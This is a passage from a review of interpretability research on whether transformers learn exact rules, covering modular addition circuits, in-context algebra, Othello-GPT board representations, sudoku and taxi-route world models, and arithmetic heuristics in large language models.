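An exact rule doesn't determine how a network computes it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found what they took to be two different methods. They named the method just described the clock. It requires multiplying numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, which attention can do because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. They then removed this ability by fixing the attention so that every position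 always counted equally, and the network still learned to add perfectly, using a method they named the pizza.

A pizza network places a and b on the dial as before and takes the point halfway between them. In the example with modulus 7, the point halfway between 5 and 4 lies at 231 degrees from the centre. The point for 1 + 1, which has the same answer, lies at 51 degrees, exactly opposite. All pairs with the same answer fall on one line through the centre, and doubling either angle gives 103 degrees, the position of 2. To double an angle t, the network can use an approximation:

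|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

Absolute values are easy for an MLP, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score of c comes out at roughly

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

which is the clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. When they are on opposite sides of the dial, the halfway point is at the centre and the factor is zero. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both land there, although their answers differ.

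Zhong and colleagues used that weakness to tell the methods apart. When they cut the fixed-attention network down to one dial at a time, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its scores, against 75 per cent for the clock formula. The network got only 32.8 per cent of the sums right with one dial and 91.4 per cent with three, with failures at particular distances between a and b. The ordinary transformer got 100 per cent with three dials. The fixed-attention network compensated for its failures by using more dials, since pairs that were opposite on one dial were close together on another. With all six, it made no mistakes.

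Zhong and colleagues also trained networks in which attention was partly fixed. As they let attention vary more freely, the networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock, though wider networks needed freer attention before they switched. All these networks scored 100 per cent on sums outside their training data, so nobody could tell from their answers which method they used. Transformers also found other methods. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached 100 per cent, and about 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers on clean circles. Others used lines or more tangled curves, which the researchers left for later study.

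### One algorithm or two?

Clock and pizza differ in their details, but McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of a single method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

The exact theorem concerns moduli that split into factors with no common divisor greater than 1, as 12 splits into 3 and 4. Suppose we add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock. When divided by 3, 9 and 5 leave remainders of 0 and 2, which add to 2. When divided by 4, they leave remainders of 1 and 1, which also add to 2. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4 is 2, so the answer is 2.

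A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 can't be split into smaller factors, but frequencies can narrow the possibilities in much the same way. In the table for modulus 7, the highest scores go to 1, 2 and 3 at frequency 1, to 2, 5 and 6 at frequency 2, and to 0, 2 and 4 at frequency 3. Only 2 is in all three groups. McCracken and colleagues call such groups approximate cosets, and proved that a neuron whose input is a simple wave switches on only for such a group. They also proved that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. When they trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies grew at about that rate.

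Their best evidence comes from replacing the input to every neuron with a fitted wave. In networks of many shapes and depths, accuracy usually stayed at 100 per cent. In the first layer of both clock and pizza networks, the wave was one function of a plus one function of b, with no product of the two. Nanda and colleagues had described neurons by products, but they fitted the neurons' activity after the ReLU, and passing a sum of two waves through a ReLU creates products. In deeper transformers, the later layers needed product terms even before the ReLU.

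A shared template describes any one network in less detail than a circuit does. McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza circuits may compute the groups differently, just as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They examined the input to the neurons of one frequency in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, more than 99 per cent of the variation lay in a flat disc, the shape produced by adding the two points on the dial, as the pizza does.

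Their result makes it doubtful that the ordinary transformer has completed the clock's multiplication before the MLP starts. It doesn't show that the two networks are the same, because Zhong and colleagues found the clearest differences between them in the final scores. On their measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right answer's score depends less on the distance between a and b, the pizza network got 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. Researchers agree that these networks add by combining waves of a few frequencies, but they disagree about where and how the combining happens, even though this may be the most thoroughly studied task in the field.

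Researchers also only partly understand how training produces waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines a two-layer fully connected network, which is simpler than a transformer. Several frequencies compete inside each neuron during training, and the neuron ends up with one of them. The researchers call this a lottery ticket mechanism, meaning that training amplifies whatever the random starting weights favoured. This is consistent with networks settling on a handful of frequencies with no obvious pattern, such as 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. But McCracken and colleagues don't know why a network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding picks up every possible frequency, while adding an embedding or another layer reduces them to a handful.

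### When the symbols have no fixed meaning

Representing numbers as waves depends on each number having a permanent place on the dial. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on a task whose symbols have no fixed meaning. Each sequence contained up to 200 facts such as "k m = q", in which the letters stand for elements of a group. A group is a set with an operation that behaves in some ways like addition: it has an identity element, which like zero changes nothing, every element has an inverse, and the grouping of terms makes no difference. The numbers on a dial form a group under clock addition, and so do the rotations and reflections of a square, where the order of the two elements can matter. The researchers reassigned the letters at random in every new sequence, so k might be the identity in one and a quarter-turn in the next, and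 storing a meaning for k in its embedding would not help.

The model learned the task anyway. It was nearly perfect even when neither the fact in question nor its reverse had appeared earlier in the sequence. Accuracy on these harder cases rose abruptly during training, much as in grokking. The model did about as well on eight-element groups that the researchers had left out of training. It did worse on structures that obey fewer of the group laws and failed on those that obey almost none.

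Todd and colleagues proposed five strategies that might explain this and, for each strategy, built test sequences that it could solve. In the examples below, each row is a separate sequence, and the accuracies are for sequences of 50 facts.

| Strategy | Earlier facts | Question | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the same fact | k m = q | k m = | q | 100% |
| Copy the reversed fact | m k = q | k m = | q | 98% |
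| Recognise the identity | q m = m | q k = | k | 99% |
| Cancel used answers | k k = m, k q = k | k m = | q | 97% |
| Regroup the terms | k k = m, k m = p, m m = r | k p = | r | 60.2% |

Cancellation works because multiplying k by different elements always gives different results. In a group with only the elements k, m and q, if k k = m and k q = k, then k m must be q. Regrouping uses the law that (k k) m = k (k m), which the model seems to have learned only partly.

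The researchers also wrote each strategy as an ordinary program. Where neither form of copying was possible, the programs together could solve 84.7 per cent of cases, averaged over sequences of different lengths, and the model solved 87.3 per cent. The totals are close enough that the strategies could account for most of the model's success, but they don't show that the model uses them. Activation patching gave direct evidence for copying. Swapping in the output of one attention head in the third layer raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. The same head also handled reversed facts. It copied whatever it attended to more than 97 per cent of the time, even in groups where reversing the order changes the answer, so it could promote a wrong answer in those groups.

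This model learned something between a single rule and a collection of separate patterns. It cancels and recognises the identity by general methods that work for letters in any role. But it has several such methods, which apply to different ranges of cases. One is unsound for some groups, and the model does worst on a law that every group obeys.

### Recovering a rule that training leaves out

In all these cases the training data included direct examples of every kind of step, so the networks could have been interpolating, that is, answering new cases by their similarity to old ones. Gray (2026), of the AI company Kortical, tried to rule this out in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*.

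Gray trained two-layer transformers to predict a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes step by step. A cell's next value is the exclusive or (XOR) of itself and its two neighbours, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. Gray chose one of the eight possible three-cell patterns and never scored the network on its outcome. If the hidden pattern is 101, the correct result is 0, but the three patterns that differ from it in one cell, 001, 111 and 100, all give 1. Predicting from the most similar patterns therefore gives the wrong answer, and Gray proved that several standard methods based on similarity must fail on the hidden pattern.

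The network predicted four steps in a row, using its predictions at each step as input to the next. A mistake on the hidden pattern therefore caused later mistakes at cells where Gray did score the network. After 50 passes through the data, only 8 of 80 runs had reached 70 per cent accuracy on the hidden pattern, Gray's threshold for success. Six of the eight patterns had no successes. Gray trained new runs on those six for 220 passes, and 47 of 60 succeeded. All ten runs succeeded on four of the patterns, while three and four out of ten succeeded on the other two. Gray confirmed that two networks that reached 100 per cent accuracy computed XOR, and found that it became readable only after the second layer.

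The study's title slightly overstates this result. The network never saw the hidden result, but the data determined it, and a program that solved the constraints could work it out from two steps. So the network inferred a missing entry from its consequences, which is more than comparing similar cases but doesn't go beyond the evidence. Gray also trained the network differently from a language model, passing probabilities from step to step so that corrections could flow back through the whole sequence. On a related rule, the network succeeded in all ten runs with this method, in one when the predictions were rounded to 0 or 1 between steps, and in none when it predicted only a single step.

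A second experiment used ordinary next-token training. Each problem chained two operations on whole numbers from 0 to 63, chosen from seven, such as XOR or shifting the binary digits one place. The model had to identify both operations from worked results, apply them to a new number and write out the steps. It trained on 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations and was tested on the remaining one. Over all 49 choices of the missing pair, its accuracy averaged 41.8 per cent, against 4.3 per cent for the best method based on similarity. On the pairs it had trained on, it scored 88 to 94 per cent. Gray also reports a comparison, for seven of the missing pairs, with a program that learned a table for each operation and then tried every combination. The program scored between 99 and 100 per cent, while the transformer scored between 11.6 and 73.2. The transformer could recombine operations, but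 far less reliably than the program, which had learned each one as a separate rule.

### What small tasks can show about large models

These experiments refute the claim that a transformer, by its design, can only memorise or compare similar cases, since a single success is enough to do so. Gray is clear that they show only that a transformer can learn an exact rule from examples, and that they leave open whether language models do the same when they train on ordinary text.

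Large models lack much of what made the addition network's rule so clear. The network had one task, one symbol for each number and only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers could check every answer and take a Fourier transform over the whole range. Strong weight decay pushed it to replace its memorised answers, and thousands of passes over the data gave it time to do so. Nanda and colleagues point out that their analysis took a lot of manual work, that their measures apply only to this task, and that larger models use more circuits on harder problems. They also could not have predicted when the jump would come.

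Small tasks are more useful for suggesting where to look in large models. Numbers keep their meaning from one text to the next, so it is useful for a language model to give each one a fixed place, and researchers who looked for wave-like number features in large models have found them. The algebra experiment shows the risk of relying on any one guess. Its letters had no fixed places, so a search for fixed waves in their embeddings could easily have found nothing, even though the model was nearly perfect at the task.

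## Do models trained only on game records learn the rules of the game?

A transformer trained only on lists of moves can learn to make legal moves almost always. The best-studied example keeps track of the board and uses it to choose its moves. It probably works out the board with many small rules, each tied to particular squares, and doesn't seem to have learned the rules of the game as a player would state them. Models trained on narrower records can fail badly as soon as a game becomes unusual.

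### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and every trapped disc then changes colour. A game record that lists only where discs were placed omits these changes, so working out which moves are legal requires reconstructing them.

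In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games. It has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc was a separate symbol, so the input didn't show which squares were neighbours. The researchers trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games from a collection of about 140,000.

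On new games, the network trained on random games rated an illegal move most likely 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the network trained on championship games and 93.29 per cent for an untrained one. To check that the network hadn't just memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained a new network on the rest. This network rated an illegal move most likely 0.02 per cent of the time.

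They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network, using probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of the squares, not much better than the rate of about 27 per cent on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7 per cent at the best layer, but on the untrained network they did little better than linear probes. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

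To find out whether the network uses this internal board, they adjusted its activations until the probe's output for one square changed, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. If the altered board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per board, against 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, against 2.59 without the adjustment. The network can't have memorised the right moves for those boards, so these results are especially good evidence that it uses its internal board to predict moves.

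### Black and white, or mine and yours

The board turned out to be linear after all. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same network and changed only the labels that the probes had to predict. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The best accuracies at any layer were:

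| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The labels matter so much because a disc's colour is the product of two quantities. Let m be 1 if the disc is "mine", meaning it belongs to the player about to move, and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. A linear probe can only add up multiples of m and t, and no such sum gives their product, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute it. The 75 per cent is about what we would expect from a probe that finds the empty squares, roughly 53 per cent of the total, and assigns colours to the rest at random.

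When discs are labeled "mine" and "yours", adding a vector is enough to change the model's representation of the board. To turn a disc from yours to mine, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. This left 0.10 errors per board, about as few as the more elaborate method. Adding the "empty" direction instead erased a disc and left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the change.

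Other parts of the network fit this description. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, so each of these heads switches between odd and even moves as the turn changes. The first layer's heads also pass on which squares the players have used. A probe for empty squares was 76.8 per cent accurate before those heads and 98.9 per cent accurate immediately after them.

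The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so a network that predicts legal moves needs to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, but it doesn't need their colours. The first team had looked for the colours that a person sees on the board, a mistake that Nanda and colleagues call "projecting our preconceptions".

The basic finding has held up in other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and recovered the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy. The idea of using games came from chess. In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues found that a language model trained on lists of chess moves predicted legal moves and appeared to track the pieces. Karvonen later reported similar board representations in chess-playing language models.

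Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents good future moves and relies on them in some positions. But Leela receives the board as its input, one token per square, so it never has to reconstruct the board from a game record.

### Sudoku by rows, columns and boxes

Choosing the wrong variables can also make a complete representation look slightly faulty. In 2026 one researcher described such a case in a forum post about a transformer trained on sudoku, in which the player fills a 9 by 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 by 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. The training data came from about 2.7 million puzzles. Each sequence listed the digits already in the grid, followed by the steps of a solving program, such as placing a 9 in row 3, column 5. Special symbols marked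 where the program made a guess or abandoned one. The eight-layer transformer was trained only to predict the next symbol, and it solved 97.5 per cent of new puzzles completely.

The researcher trained linear probes on the activations at the point where the clues end. Probes for whether a cell was filled were perfect. Probes for which digit a filled cell contained had an average AUC of 0.983, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means the probe rates every true case above every false one. That is high, but it was odd that the probes made any mistakes, because the clues had only just appeared in the input. The researcher then tried probes for whether a given digit appeared anywhere in a given row, column or box. All 243 of these probes, nine for each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, were perfect.

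This is a sensible way to store a sudoku grid. To fill an empty cell, a solver needs to know which digits are missing from its row, column and box, but not where in the row the other digits are. A network could therefore stop tracking the exact contents of filled cells. Probes for those contents would still do well, because a digit that is missing from a cell's row, column or box can't be in the cell. But row 7 and column 4 can both contain a 2 without there being a 2 in the cell where they cross.

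The directions of another set of probes support this explanation. These probes detected whether a particular digit could still go in an empty cell, and they were also perfectly accurate. If each probe's direction is the sum of three unrelated directions of equal length, one each for the cell's row, column and box, then the cosine similarity between the directions for two cells should be 1/3 when the cells share one of the three, and 2/3 when they share two. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) For the cell that the researcher examined, the similarities were 0.29 and 0.36 with cells that shared one, and 0.68 with a cell that shared two.

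The researcher also subtracted some of these directions from the activations to see whether the network used them. In one puzzle, 8 was the only digit that could go in row 2, column 6, and the network gave that move a probability of almost 1. After the researcher subtracted the direction for an 8 in row 2, the probability became tiny, and the network ranked other digits in the same cell higher. Subtracting the direction for an 8 in the column or the box had the same effect. Since the cell stayed the same, the researcher suspects that separate circuits choose the cell and the digit. In another position, after the direction for a 4 in column 9 was subtracted, the network favoured other correct moves but also suggested a 4 in a wrong cell of column 8.

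These results come from one person's post about one network. The post tests whether the network uses the directions through worked examples from a single puzzle, and it doesn't give error rates over many boards, as the Othello-GPT work does. In one example, the network seems to retain information about a failed guess. When the next guess began, a probe classified the failed digit as no longer possible in its column, although the program had restored the board. Once the network had made the new guess, the probe classified the digit as possible again. The researcher calls this part preliminary.

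### One network for several games

In both cases the researchers found the right variables by thinking about the game. The directions in which a network stores those variables are harder to predict, because they can change even when the game doesn't. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers of the same size as Othello-GPT on ordinary Othello and three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, a move changes the colour of only the two outermost discs in a trapped line.
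- In DelFlank, the game starts from a different layout, trapped discs disappear, and players may move to any square next to a disc of their own.
- Iago is ordinary Othello with the symbols scrambled, so that the symbol for one square in the ordinary game stands for a different square in Iago.

Some networks trained on a single game, and others trained on two games, with equal numbers of matches from each. All predicted legal moves almost perfectly.

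Chawla and colleagues tested whether a network trained on two sets of rules represents the board separately for each game. They fitted linear probes to each game and used the probes from one to change the network's representation of the board in the other. This changed the predicted moves nearly as well as using that game's own probes did. The probes' directions were almost the same for ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in most layers. The similarity was only about 0.67 for ordinary Othello and DelFlank, but the probes from one game still worked in the other.

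Scrambling the symbols had a different effect. In the network trained on ordinary Othello and Iago, the two sets of directions, compared one by one, had a similarity of 0.03, the same as unrelated directions. When the researchers rotated the whole space to bring one set as close as possible to the other, the similarity rose to 0.98.

A rise like this is weak evidence by itself, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has more than 130,000 adjustable angles and here it had to match only 192 directions, three for each square. Even shuffled directions reached 0.68 after the best rotation, so that is the baseline for judging the 0.98.

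A second test was harder to pass by chance. The researchers fitted one rotation to the network's activations in all layers. They then gave the network new games of ordinary Othello and rotated its activations at one layer. The network predicted the corresponding moves in Iago almost perfectly, whichever layer they chose, except the last. Without the rotation, its predictions for Iago scored −2.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing among all moves.

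The angles between the squares' directions match across the two boards, but the directions themselves differ. In effect, the network contains two rotated versions of the same board. Knowing a square's direction in one game therefore doesn't reveal its direction in the other.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that their networks use one board representation across games instead of splitting into separate parts for each. The evidence is good for the games with different rules, where the same directions work for both. It is weaker for Iago, because a network with two copies of the same mechanism, stored along different directions, could also pass both rotation tests.

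The networks still have to apply different rules to the shared board. Many openings are legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards, and the researchers traced how one network handles them. The MLP in the fourth layer responds to squares on which the two games disagree, and an attention head in the fifth layer passes this information on. Before any change, the network split its probability almost evenly between moves legal only in ordinary Othello (48 per cent) and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. Adjusting this circuit raised the ordinary Othello share to 68 per cent or lowered it to 1 per cent. The choice between rules is thus a variable that can be found and changed, at least in this network. The researchers trained each network only once, with one architecture.

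### How Othello-GPT works out the board

None of this explains how a network works out the board from a list of moves. A person would update the board one move at a time, but a transformer can't do this for a whole game, because each layer can only use what earlier layers have computed. If the board after move 20 is complete at layer 5, the network can't use it to work out the board after move 21 until layer 6. Each further move would need at least one more layer, and Othello-GPT has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves.

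In a 2024 interim report, researchers on a training programme wrote that their best guess was that Othello-GPT uses a bag of independent heuristics. One of their examples is a neuron in the second layer that activates when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It shifts the network's representation of the board towards B4, C4 and D4 all belonging to that player. This is often correct, because a disc on A4 can trap the discs on B4 and C4 against the player's disc on D4. A neuron in an earlier layer inhibits it when B4 is empty.

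But the neuron is still active when the discs weren't trapped and B4 or C4 still belongs to the other player after the move. It then shifts the network's representation of the board the wrong way, and the correct state of those squares appears only in later layers. The neuron also doesn't respond to the same arrangement of discs elsewhere on the board. The network therefore seems to have learned this line as a separate case, rather than applying one rule to every line as a player who understood Othello would.

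The group found similarly specialized neurons for choosing moves. A move is legal if one of a fixed set of straight-line patterns starts at its square, such as an empty square, two of the opponent's discs and then a disc of one's own. The group counted 1,036 such patterns on the board and found 610 neurons that each detected one or more patterns making a particular move legal. These neurons had F1 scores above 0.99, where 1 would mean that a neuron was active on every board with one of its patterns and on no others. Such neurons in three of the later layers covered about three quarters of the patterns. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played so far, which is useful because moves to the edges and corners are more often legal late in the game.

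Removing one of the pattern neurons from the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 per cent on average. Removing one from the last layer raised it by 15 per cent, so those neurons appear to suppress moves. The small effect in the middle layers might mean that many neurons overlap, but it also means no single neuron is strong evidence for the account. The group said they couldn't rule out a single concise algorithm working alongside the heuristics.

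### Legal turns on an impossible map

A network that relies on many partial rules might make legal moves even though its model of the game is inconsistent. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that the usual tests wouldn't detect this. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. Columns are rarely full, so a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move on more than 99 per cent of boards.

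They proposed two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, a continuation that is possible from only one of those positions should be allowed only after the sequence that leads to it. They applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with random variation in the length of each street, and a third on random walks through the streets.

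| Routes in training | Legal next turn | Probe finds the taxi | Same place, same continuations | Different place, correct differences found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Varied shortest | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The first column is rounded, and every model made some mistakes. All three did poorly at recognising that two routes had reached the same place, even though they appear to have learned the map when judged by the older tests. For the shortest-route model, 97 per cent of the routes it produced were the shortest.

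Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the street map from routes that the random-walk model produced. To fit these routes, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the model's, the map was much closer to the real one. So the model's errors are not just random mistakes on top of an accurate representation of the streets.

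The scores for the two shortest-route models may understate what they learned about the streets. The tests count a continuation as allowed only if the model gives every step a probability above 1 per cent. A model trained on shortest routes should give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, so it can fail the test even if it has learned that the street exists. This does not explain the random-walk model's score of 50 per cent.

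That explanation doesn't account for the detour results either. The researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely, then checked whether the model still reached its destination by real streets. Replacing 1 per cent of turns reduced the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99 to 66 per cent, and replacing 10 per cent reduced it to 6 per cent. The random-walk model did much better, still producing valid routes about half the time when three quarters of its turns were replaced.

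The same contrast appeared in Othello, where the team tested both of the original Othello-GPT networks. The one trained on random games did well on the new tests and played nearly perfect games after forced detours. The one trained on championship games failed to recognise most pairs of openings that lead to the same board, and its games broke down immediately after a detour. Vafa and colleagues say that the two networks had scored about equally on the older tests, but in the original figures the championship network already made far more illegal moves, and even the best nonlinear probes of it got about 9.4 per cent of squares wrong.

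Expert games and efficient taxi routes cover only a small part of what the rules allow, so a network trained on them can succeed by learning patterns that work in that part. Random games and routes make this much harder. The random datasets were also far larger in both experiments, so their benefit may not come from variety alone.

### From orbits to gravity

A model might also have the right variables but be unable to use them for anything except its original task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by giving trained models a little data on a new task and examining how they extrapolated. Their main example is astronomy. Kepler described the planets' orbits well enough to predict them, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. A model that had learned this law should need few examples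 to learn about forces.

Researchers trained a transformer on simulated orbits, recorded as the positions of a sun and its planets at regular intervals. It predicted orbits accurately, even in new solar systems. They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the gravitational force on a planet at each point, but it predicted the force poorly. The researchers searched for the formula that best described those predictions and found a different one for each sample of solar systems, none of which resembled Newton's.

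The model had therefore not learned Newton's law in a form it could reuse. It may still have predicted orbits using a compact rule, as Kepler did without the concept of force. Vafa and colleagues take the changing formulas as a sign of piecemeal heuristics, but the formulas describe the model after further training on forces, so they are only indirect evidence of how it predicts orbits.

One study tested Othello models on new tasks, each created by randomly labelling every board 0 or 1. It trained a model on a few labelled examples and then checked the model's answers for other games. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer when two lists of moves lead to the same board, and its answers for different boards should often differ. Both measures are necessary because a model that always answers 0 would score perfectly on the first and fail the second completely. The Othello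 models tended to treat boards alike if they had the same legal next moves, even when the discs were arranged differently.

### Can a correct board and piecemeal rules coexist?

These results can be consistent with the earlier ones. Changing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changes its moves as the rules predict, but when models of this kind learn a new task, they seem to group positions by their legal moves and rely less on the board itself. The original training rewards only the prediction of legal moves, so the last layers may emphasise the differences between boards that affect those moves. A new task learned from a few examples could easily build on the same differences, even if the complete board is available in earlier layers.

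The bag of heuristics is also compatible with a correct representation of the board. The neuron for A4 makes one of many small contributions to that representation, and the pattern neurons use the result to choose moves. A single heuristic can be wrong as long as others outweigh it. The list of 1,036 patterns is exact, because a move is legal if and only if it completes at least one of them. A network that detected every pattern correctly would always follow the rule for legal moves, although it would have learned the rule as a long list of cases.

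Late in the game, the network probably combines shortcuts with its representation of the board, and neither explains all of its behaviour. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which a probe could first read the whole board correctly with the layer at which the legal moves were first correct. From about move 30, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. With few empty squares left, the network may be able to find the legal moves by simpler means, such as checking which empty squares have the opponent's discs around them. But changing the network's representation of the board after move 30 still changed the moves, with an average of 0.112 errors against 1.988 without the change.

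By the earlier tests for a learned rule, Othello-GPT does well on familiar games and has variables that match the rule's intermediate steps, but it is unclear how general those steps are. Removing a quarter of the opening moves from its training data didn't settle this, because the remaining games still contained every local arrangement of discs, so a network that had learned each line separately would also have passed. A better experiment would remove every game in which a player traps discs along one line, such as A4 to D4, and then test the trained network on that line. The network should succeed if it has learned one rule for all lines and fail if it has learned each line separately.

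## Do large language models do arithmetic and grammar by rules or by many partial patterns?

The language models studied most closely do short sums by combining many partial results, each of which narrows down the answer. Researchers disagree about whether this is one organised method or a loose collection of tricks. In grammar, a study of invented words suggests that one model forms new nouns by similarity to words it has seen, but the study examined only the model's choices, not its internal workings. Most of the evidence comes from models trained on general text rather than on examples of a single task.

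### A bag of heuristics

The main proposal for arithmetic comes from Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argue that a language model contains many neurons that each respond to some class of problems, such as subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. An active neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that suit its class. The model's answer is the number with the highest total:

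score of c = a₁v₁(c) + a₂v₂(c) + a₃v₃(c) + …

Here c is a candidate answer, the a's are the neurons' activations on the problem, and v₁(c) is how much the first neuron, when active, raises the score of c. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection a bag of heuristics.

Suppose three neurons are active for their example, 226 − 68, and each adds 1 to the score of each answer it promotes. The first is the neuron just mentioned, and the other two are made up for illustration.

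| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 110 and 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **158** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

158 is the only number that all three neurons promote, although none of them computes the answer on its own. If one neuron fails to activate, any mistake is likely to be a number that the other two promote, such as 148 or 168. The hypothesis therefore predicts that wrong answers will often be partly right, and that accuracy will drop on kinds of problem that the heuristics cover poorly.

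A model that had memorised its answers would have no basis for answering a sum it had never seen, and deleting one stored answer would affect only that sum. In a model that uses heuristics, deleting one should reduce accuracy on a whole class of sums, including new ones. A model that had learned an exact method would be about equally reliable on all numbers within its range.

A method can add up partial evidence and still be exact. The small network that learned to add modulo 113 summed waves that each gave high scores to several answers, and only the right answer scored high on all of them. The bag-of-heuristics hypothesis includes the further claim that the parts are largely unrelated and cover the possible problems unevenly.

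### Finding the neurons that do the sums

Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They gave the models bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", using only numbers that each model encodes as a single token. For Llama 3, that means numbers up to about 1,000.

To find which parts of the model were involved, the researchers replaced the output of one attention head or MLP at a time with its output on another problem, such as 21 + 17. In the 8-billion-weight Llama, only six heads were needed for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. Three heads served all four operations, each copying either the first number, the operator or the second number to the final position. The MLPs in the second half of the network then produced the answer, which a linear probe could read from layer 16 onwards. When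 the researchers set everything outside this circuit to its average, the circuit kept 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer.

Within those later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer were enough, or roughly 1.5 per cent of them. The researchers plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and sorted the patterns they saw into types:

- Range neurons respond when one of the numbers, or the result, lies between two limits.
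- Modulo neurons respond to a particular remainder, such as an even first number.
- Pattern neurons respond to particular digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units.
- Some neurons respond when the two numbers are the same. In subtraction, such neurons can promote the answer 0.
- In division, some neurons promote a small set of unrelated results.

A program then assigned a neuron to a heuristic if the heuristic applied to at least 60 per cent of the problems that activated the neuron most strongly. It matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation. This standard is generous, because up to 40 per cent of those problems can fall outside the heuristic. The researchers also drew up the types of heuristic after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that human preconceptions may have shaped the list.

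The ablations are better evidence. When the researchers deleted all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy fell more on problems where that heuristic applied than on others. The average drop was 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. In a second experiment, they chose a problem, listed the heuristics that should apply to it and deleted the neurons that best fitted those heuristics. Accuracy fell far more than when they deleted the same number of neurons for other heuristics. The list of heuristics can therefore be used to predict which neurons the model needs for a given problem.

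To find out why the model gets some sums wrong, the researchers also compared 50 problems that it answered correctly with 50 that it didn't. In the failures, the heuristic neurons together promoted the right answer slightly less, either because some stayed inactive when they should have responded or because they promoted the right number only weakly. A shortage of heuristics wasn't the cause, since the failures had more heuristic neurons associated with them than the correct answers did.

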